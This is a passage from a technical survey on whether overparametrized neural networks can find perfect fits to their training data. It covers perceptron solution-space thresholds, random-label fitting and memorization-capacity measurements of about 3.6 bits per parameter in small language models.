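2. Take typical solutions with the largest possible margin and count the other solutions at each distance from them. In a wide flat region, this count grows steadily with distance. At high densities it dips at short distances, which shows that the region has broken into separate pieces.

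With two examples per input coordinate (n/d = 2), solutions exist up to a density of about 1.045 examples per weight, but wide flat regions exist only up to about 0.906. For 10,000 examples, perfect fits therefore first appear at about 9,570 weights and wide flat regions at about 11,040. Solutions can exist above 0.833, the limit for random labels, because the labels here follow a rule.

Baldassi and colleagues tested four algorithms with 201 input coordinates and three examples per coordinate. None found solutions at densities above the calculated limit for wide regions. This fits the idea that algorithms depend on rare clusters of solutions when weights are binary. But the systems were small, and both thresholds come from a non-rigorous method. No theorem shows that every fast algorithm must fail between the two thresholds.

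Adding parameters helps by creating wide regions of solutions alongside the isolated ones. Most solutions remain isolated even when the model is highly overparametrized, and these typical solutions do not become easier to find.

The evidence is weaker for continuous weights. Baldassi and colleagues trained a tree-committee machine with nine hidden units on 10,005 examples. Both stochastic gradient descent and a message-passing method solved fewer than half of the data sets when the network had fewer than about 3,600 weights, or more than about 2.8 examples per weight. Near that size, separate runs still found solutions that were far from identical. In a convex model, solutions would become identical as they ran out, so the researchers inferred that smaller networks also have solutions. This inference is weak because solutions in a non-convex model can stay far apart until the last ones disappear,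 as typical solutions do in the researchers' own binary model. Later tree-committee experiments by Annesi and colleagues are more convincing because they compared gradient descent with a calculated δ_s.

In deeper networks, different algorithms began to succeed at different sizes. A run counted as successful if it misclassified at most one training image. On CIFAR-10 images, stochastic gradient descent could fit the data once a convolutional network's size setting, which is proportional to the number of filters in each layer, reached 50, while Adam needed 60. At sizes in between, solutions existed, since stochastic gradient descent found them, but Adam failed to find them. *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (2025) argues more generally that the choice of optimizer affects which solutions a model can learn.

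### Random labels and jamming

In the best-known fitting experiments, Zhang and colleagues (2017) trained popular networks on a standard image data set whose labels they had replaced with random ones. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) recounts that the networks fitted these labels almost perfectly. This is good evidence for the weak form of the conjecture, but the networks were much too large to test the strong form. Some architectures do worse. When *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) repeated the test on three types of network, a recurrent network called an LSTM didn't fit the random labels perfectly.

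Physicists then studied the smallest network size at which fitting succeeds. In 2019 Spigler, Geiger and colleagues compared this threshold to jamming in packed spheres, as Franz and Parisi had done for the perceptron. But researchers who locate such a threshold by training networks measure the limit of one algorithm, and solutions may exist in smaller networks.

Baldassi and colleagues write that this work led to the view that overparametrized networks have no poor minima. They disagree because most solutions in their model are still isolated and generalize badly. But these solutions have zero training error, so they don't refute the narrower claim that minima with positive error disappear.

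Random labels may also be a special case. *Dataset Complexity Shapes Finite-Distance Loss Geometry in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that randomizing the data changed the shape of the loss around trained networks in ways that natural digit-classification tasks did not. The fitting limit for random data might therefore be a poor predictor of the limit for natural data of similar size.

### About 3.6 bits per parameter

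Counting the bits a network stores measures fitting more precisely. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities. One token takes 11 bits to specify, so a sequence takes 704. A trained model's predictions can be used to encode the sequence in fewer bits, and the reduction is the amount memorized. For example, if the model gives every correct token a probability of one half, the sequence takes 64 bits, so the model has memorized 640.

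As the data sets grew, the total number of memorized bits rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. One model with 6.86 million parameters stored about 25.1 million bits, equivalent to 35,700 complete sequences. If each token counts as a training example, the model stored about one example for every three parameters.

A parameter has room for far more than 3.6 bits. Models with 16-bit parameters stored an average of 3.51 bits per parameter, or 22% of the available space, and models with 32-bit parameters stored an average of 3.83 bits, or 12%. At first sight, this looks like a large computational gap, in which training fails to find most of the fits that the parameters could encode.

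The perceptron shows why this conclusion doesn't follow. At zero margin, it can fit at most two random labels, or two bits, per weight, regardless of the weights' precision. A perceptron with 32-bit weights therefore uses only about 6% of its bits to store labels, yet it has no computational gap, because a linear program finds solutions right up to the limit. The remaining bits can't store more labels because many different weight settings classify the data in the same way. Something similar may be true of language models, since doubling their precision raised their capacity by only 0.32 bits per parameter.

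Establishing a gap would require knowing how much data these networks could fit with the best possible parameters. Morris and colleagues note that gradient descent may not find those parameters, so they have measured only a lower bound on capacity. Their plateau also includes partly memorized sequences, so the largest data set that a model can fit perfectly contains at most as many bits as the plateau.

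### The measured limit moves with the training method

Longer training raises the measured limit. Tan, Du and Feng (2026) repeated the test in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, training all the weights of a model with 2.2 million parameters. It stored 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 steps, 3.62 after 64,000 and 3.95 after 256,000. By the end, doubling the training time added only 2 to 4%, so the last figure is probably close to the limit for this method.

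Tan and colleagues also found a case in which better training could not have helped because no good fit existed. They attached an adapter, a small set of trainable weights, to a frozen network with random weights. The adapter stored only 0.71 bits per trainable parameter. The frozen output layer could never give a token a probability above about 2%, so the adapter could store at most half of each token's 11 bits. Adding one trainable number to scale the outputs removed most of this limit and raised storage to 3.23 bits per parameter.

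In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest network that could fit a data set without error, a quantity closer to the satisfiability threshold. They trained one-layer transformers (the usual architecture of language models) on random facts, each consisting of a subject, a relation and an object. For 49,920 facts, the smallest successful network had an internal width of 19 and about 321,000 parameters. That is about 0.16 facts, or 2.18 bits, per parameter.

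This minimum depended strongly on how carefully they tuned the training. When they adjusted only the learning rate and batch size, as in earlier studies, the required width grew roughly as n^0.75. When they tuned more settings, it grew only logarithmically with n. Since the architecture was the same, the narrower solutions had existed all along, and the first method had missed them. (The logarithm applies only to the width. The table of word vectors, which grows with the number of subjects, held 99% of the parameters in the largest experiment.)

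Training also slows down as a network fills up. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained small transformers on random labels and recorded how many passes through the data they needed to reach 99% accuracy. If f is the fraction of the network's measured capacity that the data would fill, the number of passes was about

12 · e^(11.1 f)

for f between 0.02 and 0.51. At f = 0.5 this gives about 3,100 passes. A network with twice as many parameters, for which f = 0.25, needs only about 190. Overparametrization therefore makes the search much faster even when the smaller network can also fit the data.

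The number of passes depended on f but not separately on network size, so the exponential in this formula doesn't imply that fitting time grows exponentially with network size. If the pattern continues, larger networks would need no more passes than small ones at the same density, and fitting would be efficient up to at least half of the measured capacity. However, the formula is only a fit to data, and Song and Ye did not test it closer to the limit.

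Earlier training can also give a network starting weights that let it fit new data faster, even when that data has no pattern. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, trained transformers on random 100-bit sequences, then replaced all the sequences with new ones. Accuracy fell to chance but recovered much faster than it had risen the first time. The largest one-layer model, with 57 million parameters, memorized some of the new sequences after seeing them once. Since the two sets had nothing in common, the model must have learned something general about storing sequences.

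| Measurement | Data and criterion | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random tokens, total bits stored | 3.51 (16-bit), 3.83 (32-bit) |
| Tan and colleagues | Random tokens, total bits stored | 3.04 to 3.95, rising with training time |
| Basareh and colleagues | At least 1,560 random facts, all correct | 2.04 to 2.19 |
| Song and Ye | Random labels, total bits stored | 0.785 |
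| Nguyen and colleagues | Random bits, 90% correct | 0.5 to 1 |

These figures differ by a factor of up to eight. The experiments used different architectures, data and training budgets, so the table doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the search and how much from what the networks can represent.

### Language models that never reach zero error

Large language models usually finish their main training with a clearly positive training error. Morris and colleagues give the example of a 2024 model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens of text, which take up about 7 terabytes. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model could memorize about 3.6 gigabytes. Even if it used all 16 bits of every parameter, it would hold only 16 gigabytes. A perfect fit almost certainly doesn't exist, because the model would have to compress the text more than 400-fold to reproduce it exactly.

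By the definition used here, such a model is not overparametrized, despite its size. The conjecture concerns problems that have a perfect fit, so the success of this kind of training is not evidence for it. It is also unknown whether gradient descent gets close to the lowest training error possible for a model of that size, because nobody knows what that lowest error is. The training error would fall steadily in much the same way whether or not far better parameters existed.

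Fine-tuning, which continues training on a smaller data set, can make the same model overparametrized again. For example, 10,000 examples of 500 tokens each contain at most about 85 million bits, if one token takes 17 bits to specify. That is 0.3% of what 8 billion parameters could store at 3.6 bits each. A perfect fit very probably exists at such a low density, and the experiments on random data suggest that gradient descent would find it quickly.
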